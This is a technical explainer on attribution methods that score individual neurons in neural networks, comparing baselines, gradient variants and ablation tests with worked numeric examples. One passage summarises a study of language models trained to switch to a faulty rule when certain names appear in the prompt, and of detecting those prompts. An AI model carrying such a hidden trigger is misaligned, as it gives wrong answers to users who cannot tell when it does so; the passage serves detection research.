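DeepLIFT can give different scores for two networks that produce identical outputs for every input, because its scores depend on how a network carries out its computation. Its published rules also cover only weighted sums and functions of one input. Most current language models use gated neurons, which multiply two inputs together, so DeepLIFT needs an extra rule to handle them.

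### Averaging the slope along a path

Another remedy is to average the slope over many points between the baseline and the actual activation, then multiply by the distance between the two. In the overshoot example, the slope is 0 from 0 to 1 and 1 from 1 to 1.2, so its average is 0.2 / 1.2 = 1/6, and the result is 1.2 × 1/6 = 0.2. A computer has to approximate this with a finite number of points. Ten evenly spaced points that end at 1.2 give 0.24, and a hundred give 0.204.

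If only one neuron moves, this average always gives the exact effect of ablating it, but takes more computation than the ablation. It saves time only when many neurons move together, because the same few passes then score all of them. Moving them together also changes the scores for the saturated pair. As both activations rise from 0 to 1, each neuron's slope is 1 until their sum reaches 1, halfway along, and 0 after that, so each neuron scores 0.5. If the second neuron had stayed at 1, the first neuron's slope would have been 0 throughout, and it would have scored 0.

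Dhamdhere and colleagues move all the neurons by moving the input. Their measure, conductance, starts from a baseline input (a black image, or a text whose token vectors are all zero) and changes it gradually into the real one. At each step, every neuron's activation changes a little, and conductance adds up the gradient times that change:

conductance ≈ Σ g_k × (a_k − a_(k−1))

where *a_k* and *g_k* are the activation and gradient at step *k*. For a neuron a = 2x that feeds min(a, 1), as *x* goes from 0 to 1, the gradient is 1 until the activation reaches 1 and 0 from there to 2. The conductance is 1, whereas activation times gradient is 0. (Two toy examples in the paper don't work as printed. This one has a maximum where it needs a minimum, and the overshoot example puts the input just below the threshold, where the gradient is 0 and there is no overshoot. It works just above.)

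The original definition seemed to need much more computation, because it followed the effect of each input variable, such as a pixel, through the neuron and then summed over all the variables. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) showed in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that the sum is unnecessary. By the chain rule, the effects of all the input variables on a neuron add up to the rate at which its activation changes along the path. This gives the short formula above, which they call neuron integrated gradients.

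Melander and colleagues derive activation times gradient as a special case. If the slope g is the same at every step, it can be factored out of the sum. The remaining terms add up to the total change in activation, a − b, so the result is (a − b) × g.

The conductances of all neurons in a layer add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the real input and the baseline. This property, called completeness, requires everything that reaches the output to pass through that layer. In a transformer, the residual stream bypasses each MLP block, so the conductances of one block's neurons don't have to add up to the whole difference. Melander and colleagues make this point about an image transformer, where removing an entire MLP block typically reduced the model's performance by only about 10%.

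Studies of language models often use variants that closely resemble conductance. Arora and colleagues describe one that averages the gradient along the input path, then multiplies that average by the neuron's total change. The two agree if the neuron changes at a steady rate. But suppose the gradient is 1 during the first half of the path and 0 during the second, and the neuron goes from 0 to 1 entirely in the second half. Its conductance is 0 because it changed only while the gradient was 0, but the variant gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Another variant keeps the input fixed and moves the activations directly from their baselines to their actual values. A result for "integrated gradients" on neurons can come from any of these calculations.

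All of them also rely on gradients at points the model would never normally reach. For example, token vectors scaled halfway to zero don't correspond to any text, and nothing in training determined how the model should respond to them.

### Early tests against ablation

In 2018, Dhamdhere and colleagues compared four measures against ablation on 100 photographs, using an image network trained on ImageNet. They scored filters, each of which applies the same weights at every position in the image. For each photograph and measure, they removed the ten highest-ranked filters one at a time and recorded the fall in the logit of the predicted label. The correlation with these falls was 0.92 for activation times gradient and 0.79 for conductance. Internal influence, which averages the gradient along the path without multiplying by activation, had a correlation of 0.49, and activation alone had 0.07.

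The paper discounts the win for activation times gradient, arguing that removing one filter at a time is much like measuring a gradient, so the test favours gradient-based scores. This objection is reasonable if the aim is to find filters that matter jointly, but the test is the right one for a reader who wants to know what removing one unit would do. The choice of filters is a more serious limitation. The researchers tested each measure only on its own top ten filters, so the four correlations are based on different sets of filters and can't show whether a measure ranked important filters too low.

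Conductance outperformed activation times gradient in a test on whole classes. Dhamdhere and colleagues averaged each measure over images with the same label, picked the top filters and trained simple classifiers on them. With five filters, accuracy averaged 69% for conductance and 57% for activation times gradient. With twenty, the figures were 88% and 84%.

The 2018 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues ran a harder ablation test on a network that reads handwritten digits. For each image, they took the 10% of neurons in a layer that differed most from their activations on a black image and reset them all at once. The error is the average gap between the change in the output and the sum of the removed neurons' scores:

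| Method | Error, first layer | Error, second layer | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation difference times gradient | 457.3 | 255.3 | 14 s |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule only | 454.4 | 255.1 | 14 s |
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15 s |
| Neuron integrated gradients, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 s |
| Neuron integrated gradients, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 | 1,083 s |

Averaging along a path took at least 40 times as long as the plain gradient and did no better. Only DeepLIFT with its default rules, which include RevealCancel, clearly reduced the error. The paper warns that the plain gradient may not do as well on other networks, since this one may have had little saturation. Both experiments used small image networks, so they are weak evidence of how the methods compare on a transformer with dozens of layers.

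### Changing the backward pass

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) designed relevance patching (*RelP*) for transformers. Like attribution patching, it multiplies a difference in activation by a coefficient, but it computes the coefficient with a backward pass that treats certain quantities as constants. This makes most of the network behave like a linear function for that one input. The forward pass doesn't change, so the model's output stays the same.

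One such quantity is inside the activation function. Swish multiplies its input *z* by a factor 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which also depends on *z*. At z = 2, the factor is 0.88 and the output is 1.76, so the output would fall by 1.76 if *z* became 0. The true slope is 1.09, because a change in *z* also changes the factor. Multiplying the slope by *z* gives 2.18, which overestimates the fall. Freezing the factor makes the coefficient 0.88, and 2 × 0.88 = 1.76 matches the fall exactly. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the same coefficient when the reference is 0.

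RelP does something similar with normalisation. Before each block, a transformer divides the residual stream by its root mean square, and RelP treats that divisor as a constant when computing gradients. If the stream is (3, 4), the divisor is 3.54 and the normalised stream is (0.85, 1.13). Let the target be the first normalised entry. Multiplying each original entry by its ordinary gradient gives 0.54 and −0.54, which sum to 0 although the target is 0.85. With the divisor held constant, the scores are 0.85 and 0. Setting the first entry to zero lowers the target by 0.85, which matches its score.

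This makes the frozen version less accurate for the second entry. Removing that entry shrinks the overall size and raises the target from 0.85 to 1.41. The ordinary gradient comes close to this effect, but the frozen version misses it completely. In a real model, the stream has thousands of entries and one neuron barely changes its overall size, so this error should usually be small.

RelP also freezes the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. Gated neurons need a different fix because their activation is a product of two factors that both depend on the input. With a gate sum of 2 and an input sum of −1.5, the activation is −2.64. Multiplying each sum by its gradient, with the Swish factor frozen, credits −2.64 to each, for a total of −5.28. The "half rule" halves the gradient through the product, so each gets −1.32. Arora and colleagues show that without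 this rule the credit doubles every time a path crosses a gated MLP block, so it would grow about a thousandfold on a path through ten blocks.

Jafari and colleagues tested the method on sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the park. John gave a book to", where the model should continue with "Mary". They replaced the output of a whole MLP block with its output on the same sentence with the names swapped, and compared the measured effects with the estimates over 100 pairs of prompts. In GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for the ordinary gradient and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement was much smaller for attention blocks. RelP also needs its own choice of rules for each new architecture.

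These figures are for whole blocks, whose outputs can change the size of the stream considerably, so they probably exaggerate the benefit for single neurons. Arora and colleagues were the first to apply RelP to individual MLP neurons, and they used it to find their small circuits for verb agreement.

RelP wouldn't correct the scores in either of the toy networks above. For a ReLU, the frozen factor is 1 when the input is positive and 0 when it is negative, the same as the ordinary slope, so the overshooting neuron would still score 1.2 and the saturated pair would still score 0.

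The estimate also depends on where the gradient is computed. Jafari and colleagues compute it on the original prompt, whereas *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* computes it on the altered prompt and estimates the effect of restoring the original activations. In the overshoot example, the gradient is 0 at an activation of 0, so computing it there gives an estimate of 0 instead of 1.2. The correct value is 0.2.

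### How straight the responses are in language models

Overshoot and saturation happen only where the target is a nonlinear function of the activation. In *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024) measured how common such nonlinearity is by shifting the activations of single MLP neurons in seven language models up and down in small steps. The prompts asked for facts, such as the capital of Japan, and the target was the probability of the correct token. The researchers called a neuron linear if shifts of up to 2 in either direction correlated at 0.95 or higher with the changes in probability.

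Between 92% and 97% of randomly chosen neurons passed the linearity test in six of the models, which ranged from BERT, an older text model, to Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B only 65% passed, and Zhao and colleagues don't explain why. In four models they also tested the neurons with the largest gradients, and 88% to 96% were linear. Most random neurons have tiny effects, which might make them look more linear than the important ones, so testing only random neurons could have been misleading.

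The threshold of 0.95 is fairly lenient. Suppose the target is ReLU(*s* + 1), where *s* is the shift. This function is flat for the lowest quarter of the range from −2 to 2, yet the correlation is about 0.98. Extrapolating from the gradient at *s* = 0 gives a fall of 2 for a shift of −2, but the real fall is 1. A neuron can therefore pass the test even if its score is twice what it should be. Correlations also weakened as the shifts grew, and ablating a neuron with an extreme activation may require a shift well beyond 2.

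Effects were less additive across neurons. When the researchers shifted 4,096 neurons at once by up to 0.5, the predicted and actual changes still had a correlation of at least 0.7 in both models. With shifts of up to 2, the correlation was above 0.8 in BERT but only above 0.5 in Llama 2 7B.

The ordinary gradient matched the measured slopes well in size, with an average correlation of 0.96, but not in sign. With signs included, the correlation was about −0.9 in the two BERT models and between −0.13 and 0.30 in the others. Zhao and colleagues correct for this with NeurGrad, which multiplies the gradient by the sign of the activation. They found the correction by experiment and don't explain why it works.

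The result is puzzling because, for small shifts, the measured slope should equal the gradient, including its sign. One possible explanation is that the experiments counted a shift as positive when it increased the activation's size, so that going from −1 to −1.2 counted as +0.2. This would reverse the sign of the measured slope for every neuron with a negative activation. The correlation would then be close to −1 in BERT, which uses GELU and probably has mostly slightly negative activations, and close to 0 in gated models, where activations of both signs are common. Both predictions fit the data. Whatever the reason, multiplying NeurGrad's value by the size of the activation gives a × g again, so the correction doesn't change the score in this section.

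NeurGrad took 0.16 seconds per run on Llama 2 7B, while integrated gradients took 19 seconds. In all six models where the researchers could run both methods, NeurGrad's estimates correlated more strongly with the measured slopes. Integrated gradients had a slightly smaller average error in two of those models and about half NeurGrad's error in Llama 3.1 8B.

Gradients alone don't single out a small group of neurons. Zhao and colleagues sorted neurons by the size of their gradients and added up those sizes in order, and found that the total kept growing until nearly all the neurons were included. About half the neurons raised the probability of the correct token when shifted upward, and half lowered it. By contrast, Melander and colleagues found that at every layer they examined in an image network, contributions, which combine activation and gradient, were concentrated in fewer units than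 activations were.

### Noise in local gradients

Melander and colleagues describe activation times gradient as prone to noisy fluctuations because it uses the gradient at a single point, but they don't report how large the fluctuations are. Their method, CODEC, which finds groups of neurons that tend to contribute together, averages gradients over ten steps by default. Contributions were sparser than activations with either calculation, so that pattern doesn't seem to depend on the choice, though the ranking of individual neurons might.

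In language models, ordinary gradients had a correlation of 0.96 with the size of single neurons' effects, but only 0.006 with the effects of GPT-2 Large's MLP blocks. The size of the change can explain much of this difference. Replacing a block's whole output changes thousands of neurons' contributions at once, which is enough to change the gradient, while shifting one neuron by 2 usually isn't. The evidence so far therefore supports the plain product more for ranking single neurons than for estimating the combined effect of a large group.

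Averaging over ten steps takes roughly ten times as much compute. On a version of Gemma 3n with 5.4 billion parameters, Melander and colleagues needed 0.7 seconds per input for a variant of activation times gradient and about 8 seconds for integrated gradients. Alternatively, one can rank all the neurons with the faster score and then ablate the top 50 one at a time, which takes 50 extra forward passes. This corrects overshoot for those 50 neurons, but it misses any saturated neuron that the faster score ranked below them.

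## Ways of combining deviation and gradient in one score

Researchers can combine a neuron's deviation with its gradient in at least five ways. The simplest is to multiply the gradient by the activation's difference from the population mean, which estimates the effect of mean ablation. Another is to multiply the gradient by the z-score, but the resulting ranking can change even when the network's computation doesn't.

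| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Mean difference times gradient | (a − mean) × g |
| Z-score times gradient | z × g |
| Filtered attribution | (a − mean) × g, only for neurons whose activation is unusual |
| Standardised attribution | (t − mean of t) / (standard deviation of t), where t = (a − mean) × g |
| Prompt difference times gradient | (a − a′) × g, where a′ is the activation on a second prompt |

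Only the last of these has a settled name, attribution patching. Shrikumar and colleagues (2018) called the general form (a − b) × g, where *b* can be any baseline, "gradient × difference-from-reference".

### What subtracting the mean measures

*Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* derives a × g by extending a straight line from the actual activation down to 0. Extending the same line to the mean gives

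y(mean) ≈ y(a) + (mean − a) × g

so the fall in the target under mean ablation is about (a − mean) × g. This is the formula behind the earlier estimate of 1.0 for neuron A.

Computing the score in the residual stream gives the same result. For neuron A, mean ablation changes the stream by (−1, 2). The gradient with respect to the stream is (0.2, −0.4), so the dot product is −0.2 − 0.8 = −1.0.

To compare the scores without any approximation error, suppose the target is exactly a weighted sum of the activations of four new neurons:

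y = 2P + 0.01Q + R − 1.5S

The gradients are then constant, and every ablation estimate is exact.

| Neuron | Mean | SD | a | g | z | a × g | (a − mean) × g | z × g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5.0 | 0.5 | 5.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 10.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Q | 0.2 | 0.4 | 4.2 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.042 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1 | 5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| S | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −4 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

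Sorting the neurons by the size of each number, ignoring its sign, produces four different orders:

| Sorted by | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | P | Q | R | S |
| z | Q | R | S | P |
| a × g | P | R | Q | S |
| (a − mean) × g | S | R | P | Q |
| z × g | S | R | P | Q |

Neuron P adds about 10 to the target on every input, so a × g ranks it first even though its contribution to this input is almost the same as usual. Neuron Q has a very unusual activation, but that activation hardly affects the target. Both fall to the bottom of the ranking when the score combines the mean and the gradient.

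S matters because it is silent on this example. It normally lowers the target by 3, so the target is 3 higher than it would be if S had its usual activation. The zero-baseline score, a × g, is 0 for S. This is correct for zero ablation, since setting a silent neuron to 0 changes nothing, but it means that ranking by a × g can't show that an answer depended on a neuron being silent. Exact zeros are rare in gated models, but the score has nearly the same problem when an activation is close to zero.

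The mean-based scores add up to 0.4 + 0.04 + 2.5 + 3 = 5.94, which is the difference between the target on this example, 13.442, and its population average, 7.502. The a × g scores add up to the full 13.442, of which 10 is P's usual contribution. With a nonlinear target, these equalities would hold only approximately.

### Filtering out ordinary activations

A filter limits the ranking to neurons whose activations deviate enough from their means. It might keep only neurons with |z| of at least 3 and rank them by (a − mean) × g. In the example, this removes P and leaves S, R and Q, in that order. Ranking the remaining neurons by a × g would put S last again, so the filter doesn't correct for using zero as the baseline.

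Filters often leave a long list of neurons. A filter that keeps activations above a neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd, the range where Tigges and colleagues found most of the influence, passes 6% of the population's activations by definition. In Qwen3-8B, that averages about 26,500 neurons per token, so most of the narrowing still has to come from the attribution.

A filter can also remove neurons with large effects. Suppose a neuron has a standard deviation of 10, an activation 5 above its mean and a gradient of 1. Its z-score is 0.5, so the filter drops it, yet mean ablation would lower the target by about 5, more than for any of the four neurons above. The neuron is worth keeping if the goal is to find which neurons the answer depended on, but someone looking for what was unusual about the input can reasonably leave it out, because a neuron with roughly Gaussian activations is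 at least this far from its mean on about 62% of inputs.

### Why multiplying by the z-score is risky

In the example, (a − mean) × g and z × g rank the four neurons in the same order because z × g is (a − mean) × g divided by the neuron's standard deviation, which is almost the same for all four. But a neuron's standard deviation depends on the scale of its activation, which can change without changing what the network computes.

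Suppose R is a ReLU neuron, and multiply its input weights by 10. Since ReLU(10s) = 10 × ReLU(s), its activation becomes ten times as large on every input. Then divide its output vector *w* by 10. The neuron's contribution to the stream, *a* times *w*, is the same as before:

(10a) × (w / 10) = a × w

Every later layer therefore receives the same stream, and the network gives the same output for every possible input. The scores for R are now as follows:

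| Quantity | Original R | Rescaled R |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 3 | 30 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 5 |
| Gradient | 1 | 0.1 |
| z | 5 | 5 |
| a × g | 3 | 3 |
| (a − mean) × g | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| z × g | 5 | 0.5 |

R's z × g score has fallen from well above P's 0.8 to below it. Dividing R's input weights by 10 instead would have raised its score to 50. In general, making a neuron's activation *k* times as large divides its z × g score by *k*, so a suitable *k* can move any neuron with a nonzero score to any place in the ranking.

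The problem is a mismatch of units. The gradient measures the change in the target per unit of activation, whereas the z-score counts standard deviations. To match the z-score, the gradient should measure the change in the target per standard deviation, which is SD × g. Multiplying the two gives

z × (SD × g) = (a − mean) × g

so correcting the units leads back to the mean difference times the gradient.

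Rescaling doesn't change any of the other scores. In (a − mean) × g and (a − a′) × g, the factor *k* in the difference cancels the 1/*k* in the gradient. Standardised attributions use only these products, so they stay the same too. Filters based on z-scores or percentiles are also unaffected, because neither measure depends on scale. Rescaling does change rankings by activation alone or gradient alone.

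SwiGLU neurons allow the same rescaling through the input weights *u*, even by a negative factor, because the activation is proportional to u · x. Reversing the signs of both *u* and *w* turns an activation of −2.64 into +2.64 without changing the neuron's contribution. An activation at the 2nd percentile then moves to the 98th, so a filter that keeps only high activations would drop the neuron in one version of the network and keep it in the other. A filter for gated neurons should therefore accept both extremes. GELU isn't proportional to its input, so GPT-2's neurons have no exact equivalent of the rescaling or the sign reversal.

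Training gives every neuron some definite scale, so the argument doesn't show how badly z × g performs in practice. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* includes a direct test, using absolute values throughout. For each of a million prompts, the researchers took the five highest-scoring neurons in every layer and looked for groups of neurons that could explain the model's prediction. They repeated this with several scores and used causal tests to count the prompts that the first 10,000 groups explained:

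| Score, ignoring signs | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| a × g | 9.94% |
| z × g | 9.04% |
| g alone | 6.31% |
| a × length of w | 2.74% |
| a alone | 2.72% |
| z alone | 2.53% |

The gradients are of the log-probability of the model's top prediction. Multiplying the gradient by the z-score did slightly worse than multiplying it by the raw activation, and both products did clearly better than either of their factors alone. Multiplying the activation by the length of *w* removes the effect of rescaling, but this hardly changed the result. Differences in scale may have been a minor problem in this model, or activation size may be such a weak guide that fixing its scale doesn't help.

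For comparison, the researchers took the groups found with a × g and shuffled neurons between them within each layer. The shuffled groups explained slightly more prompts than the groups found with any of the three scores that don't use a gradient. But the shuffled groups still contained only neurons selected with a × g, so they weren't entirely random.

The study didn't test (a − mean) × g, and it measured how useful a score is for finding groups rather than how well the score predicts the effect of ablating one neuron. So it supports combining the two kinds of information, but it doesn't show which baseline to subtract.

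### Comparing an attribution with its usual values

A z-score can also be computed for the attribution itself. A neuron's attribution on one input is *t* = (*a* − mean) × *g*, where *a* is the neuron's activation, mean is its average activation over the population, and *g* is the gradient of the output with respect to *a*. Subtracting the population mean of *t* from its value on the input, then dividing by the population standard deviation of *t*, gives the z-score. This z-score measures how unusual the neuron's effect is on that input.

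For a linear target, this adds almost nothing. The gradient is constant, so *t* is the deviation multiplied by a fixed number. Its population mean is 0, its standard deviation is SD × |g|, and its z-score is the activation's own z-score, with the sign reversed if the gradient is negative. This ranking also needs a minimum size for *t*, because Q would again come first with a score of 10, although its effect on the target is only 0.04.

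The method becomes useful when the gradient varies between inputs. Suppose a neuron has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and its gradient is usually either 0.05 or −0.05, regardless of its activation. Its attributions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05. On the example, its activation is 3 and its gradient is 1, so *t* is 1 and the z-score of *t* is 20. The z-score is high because the output is about 20 times as sensitive to the neuron as usual. The activation is only one standard deviation above its mean, so a filter on activations would have removed the neuron.

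The target has to make sense for every input in the population, and the logit of "Austin" makes little sense for a cake recipe. The log-probability of the model's top prediction works for any input, but its gradients shrink as the model becomes more confident. If the model is confident on most of the population but uncertain on the input being scored, nearly every neuron's attribution could look unusually large.

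Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, avoided this problem by using only yes-or-no questions and taking the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits as the target. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one set of names and to use a faulty rule when it contained another. For each prompt, they estimated how mean-ablating each attention head would change the target. They measured how far these estimates lay from those on trusted prompts using Mahalanobis distance, which extends the z-score to many variables and accounts for correlations between them.

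The aim was to detect prompts on which the model used the faulty rule, not to rank heads. EleutherAI's *MAD Research Update* reports average results for Mistral 7B as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. The estimated effects reached 0.805, while plain residual stream activations reached 0.871. With another outlier measure, which compares each point with its nearest neighbours, the two were nearly equal, at 0.849 and 0.846 respectively.

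The difference was much larger on one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, than in the averages. The estimated effects scored 0.908 on this task, while the activations scored only 0.568, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. An unusual effect can therefore be detectable even when the activations look ordinary. These experiments used attention heads, so they don't show how well the method would work for individual MLP neurons.

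### Zero, the mean or another prompt

Replacing the population mean with the activation on a second prompt allows a narrower comparison. Suppose the second prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Oakland, and the four neurons have the activations below on it. All scores use the gradients from the Dallas question:

| Neuron | Activation, Dallas | Activation, Oakland | Zero baseline | Mean baseline | Oakland baseline |
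|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5.2 | 5.1 | 10.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Q | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0.042 | 0.04 | 0.0 |
| R | 3.0 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| S | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

S is inactive on both questions. This distinguishes questions about capitals from general text, so S counts when compared with the population mean, but it can't explain why one answer was "Austin" and the other "Sacramento". Only R helps much to explain that difference.

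Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a reference by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" With a reference of zero, a neuron's score measures everything it contributed. With the population mean, the score measures what the neuron contributed beyond its usual amount, and with a second prompt, it measures what differed between the two cases.

A second prompt has practical drawbacks. The two prompts must line up token by token, or the score compares activations at positions with different roles. Researchers also have to think of the contrast beforehand. Arora and colleagues used matched pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent" in their main tests. They then repeated the work with a zero baseline because, for many behaviours of interest, researchers may have no hypothesis to build pairs from.

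In the tests without pairs, the researchers scored neurons against zero but evaluated the resulting circuits by mean-ablating every neuron outside them. A neuron like P would score high and enter the circuit, although setting it to its mean would have changed the output very little. Scoring against the mean would have matched the evaluation more closely.

Zero is popular largely because it is convenient. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) uses a × g for models with 4 to 20 billion parameters because it needs only one backward pass. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses zero instead of a second prompt to avoid running that prompt and storing its activations.

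The second of these papers also tests whether the choice of baseline matters, using neuron scores computed with RelP's modified gradients and averaged over 400 prompts. The zero baseline and the second-prompt baseline gave the same top 50 neurons in the same order, and their top 1,024 had 944 neurons in common. The rankings would agree this closely if the top neurons were close to zero on the second prompts, as R nearly is. However, averaging can hide differences on individual prompts, and the baselines could disagree more on a task where always-active neurons are important.

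The baseline also affects the accuracy of the estimate. Take the earlier overshoot example, y = ReLU(a − 1) with an activation of 1.2, and suppose the neuron's mean is 0.9. The target is 0.2, and it falls to 0 whether the activation goes to 0 or to 0.9:

| Baseline | Estimated fall | Actual fall | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

For any baseline *b* between 0 and 1, the error is 1 − *b*, the distance over which the estimate wrongly uses a slope of 1. A baseline closer to *a* leaves less distance over which such errors can build up. The mean is closer than zero only if it lies between 0 and 2*a*. For S, zero is at distance 0 and the mean is at distance 2.

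*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows that, for a smooth target, the largest part of the error is usually ½ × c × d², where *d* is the change in activation and *c* is the rate at which the gradient changes. The value of *c* depends mainly on later layers. Across three models, it was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the unit's own activation function, and the two had a correlation of 0.04. The shape of ReLU or Swish is therefore a poor predictor of how accurate a neuron's score will be.

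Adding the term ½ × c × d² to the estimate reduced its error by 56–67% for the weighted sums that go into MLP neurons, but by only 2–7% for the neurons' activations. Zhang and Wang attribute this to the target's nearly linear response to activations, which would make all the scores here more reliable. But the improvement can also be small because the term doesn't capture the kind of error involved. In the ReLU example, *c* is 0 at an activation of 1.2, so the correction would leave the error of 1.0 unchanged.

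### Means that a neuron never reaches

The mean can be a value that the neuron never outputs. For example, the earlier neuron with peaks at −2 and 2 has a mean of 0. Suppose it outputs only those two values and the target is |a|, which is then 2 on every input. When the activation is 2, the gradient is 1 and the score is (2 − 0) × 1 = 2. Mean ablation lowers the target by 2, but only because it sets the activation to 0, which never occurs. Switching the activation between −2 and 2 doesn't change the target.

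One alternative is to measure deviation from the neuron's most common value instead of its mean, as in the "peak ablation" of *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. This makes sense for a neuron that usually stays near one value and occasionally departs from it. For the neuron with two equal peaks, the result depends on which value happens to be slightly more common in the sample. If that value is 2, the score is 0, which is correct. If it is −2, the score is (2 + 2) × 1 = 4, which is further from the correct score than the mean-based one. In the earlier experiments on Mistral 7B, peaks also did only slightly better than means.

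A second reply is that (a − mean) × g doesn't require the neuron to be at its mean. Suppose we replaced the activation with each of the *N* population values *a_j* in turn and estimated every effect from the gradient. The average estimate would be

(1/N) × Σ (a − a_j) × g = (a − mean) × g

The score is therefore also the average estimated effect of swapping in values that the neuron actually produces. For the neuron with two peaks, these estimates are 0 and 4, which average 2. The true effects are both 0, so the score is still wrong, but the error comes from extending the slope at 2 to −2, not from using a mean.

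By the same equation, the mean-based score is the average of the scores against each member of the population. Using a second prompt as the baseline is the special case of a population of one. If general text is too broad and a single prompt too narrow, one can average over, say, 200 questions about other state capitals.

A second prompt has another advantage when many neurons change at once, because its activations all occurred together on a real input. Setting thousands of neurons to their separate means can produce a combination that no input would, even if each mean is an ordinary value for its neuron. DeepLIFT avoids such combinations by running a reference input through the network.

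### Calculating the scores

The calculation for (a − mean) × g has six steps:

1. Choose a population and run the model on it. For each neuron, add up the activations and their squares, which is enough to calculate the mean and standard deviation later.
2. Run the model on the example and store every neuron's activation at every token.
3. Choose a target, such as the logit of "Austin", and run one backward pass to get the gradient for each stored activation.
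4. Subtract each neuron's mean from its activation and multiply the result by the gradient.
5. Rank the results by size, but keep the signs.
6. Ablate the highest-ranked neurons one at a time to check the estimates.

Ranking whole neurons instead of neuron-token pairs requires combining each neuron's scores across tokens. Adding them estimates the effect of ablating the neuron at every token at once. Taking the maximum, as *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding* does, keeps only the score from the token where the neuron gave the most support. If a neuron scores 2 at one token and −1.5 at another, the sum is 0.5 and the maximum is 2.

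The other scores need small changes. A filter removes neurons between the fourth and fifth steps. A comparison between prompts replaces the first step with a single run on the second prompt. Standardised attributions require the most computation, because every input in the population needs its own backward pass and target.

The population run only needs to be done once, because every later example can use the same statistics. For Qwen3-8B, storing two four-byte numbers for each of the 442,368 neurons takes about 3.5 megabytes. A histogram with 100 bins per neuron, for estimating percentiles, takes about 177 megabytes. With 10,000 independent tokens, the typical error in a neuron's mean is 1% of its standard deviation. Neighbouring tokens in a text aren't independent, so a real population needs more tokens to reach the same precision.

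Once the activation statistics are computed, scoring each new example takes one forward and one backward pass. A backward pass usually needs about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the total is about three forward passes' worth. Ablating every neuron in Qwen3-8B separately would take about 147,000 times as much compute. Scoring with (a − mean) × g takes almost no more compute than scoring with a × g.

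To decide which estimates need checking, Zhang and Wang propose dividing the error term ½ × c × d² by the estimate and flagging any component for which the ratio is large. In Pythia-410M, a small open language model, a cutoff of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those flagged had an error that large. Each ratio takes an extra backward pass, whereas ablating one neuron takes a single forward pass and gives the exact effect. For a short list of neurons, ablating them all therefore takes less compute and is more accurate.

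Those ablations may also improve the estimates for the remaining neurons. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) measure the exact effects of a few components, learn how the gradient estimates tend to be wrong, and use this to correct the estimates for the rest. This could help with neurons that a single backward pass ranked too low.

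## Whether the top-ranked neurons control the answer

Ablating neurons one at a time shows whether each score is accurate, but not whether the top-ranked neurons, say the top fifty, together decide the answer. If they do, changing them should change the answer, and the model should still give the original answer when every other neuron is set to an ordinary value.

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, recommends gradient rankings as a first step when there are many candidates. Researchers then typically intervene on the top-ranked components to confirm that they are responsible for the behavior.

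### A fair ablation test

The basic test ranks the neurons for an example, ablates the top *k* at once and records how far the target falls. It then repeats the ablation with other sets of *k* neurons. Random sets give a baseline for how much ablating any *k* neurons lowers the target. The top *k* by activation alone and by gradient alone show whether combining the two helped.

The linear example with neurons P, Q, R and S gives a miniature version with *k* = 1:

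| Ranking | Neuron chosen | Fall in target, mean ablation | Fall in target, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a − mean) × g | S | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| a × g | P | 0.4 | 10.4 |
| g alone | P | 0.4 | 10.4 |
| z alone | Q | 0.04 | 0.042 |
| Random (average) | any | 1.5 | 3.4 |

The mean-based score is clearly the better score under mean ablation. Under zero ablation it does worse than a random choice, because S is already at 0 and zeroing it changes nothing. Each kind of ablation favors the score that uses the same baseline, so a comparison of the two scores should report results under both ablations or explain why one ablation fits the question.

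Accurate scores for individual neurons may not predict the effect of ablating them together. Suppose the top 100 neurons include 50 that each raise the target by 0.1 and 50 that each lower it by 0.1. Ablating all of them leaves the target unchanged, so it makes sense to ablate the two groups separately. Neurons in different layers can also share one effect. If neuron U affects the target only by activating neuron D, and D adds 1 to the target, both can score 1. Ablating both lowers the target by 1, although their scores add up to 2.

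Random sets are most informative when they resemble the selected neurons in other respects. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) studies "keystone" neurons, a small set whose removal makes a language model collapse. The paper compares them with random sets of the same size drawn from a single type of weight matrix, and with the neurons that have the largest weights. It also ablates progressively larger random sets. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy on all four benchmarks fell to zero only when the random set approached 10% of all neurons.

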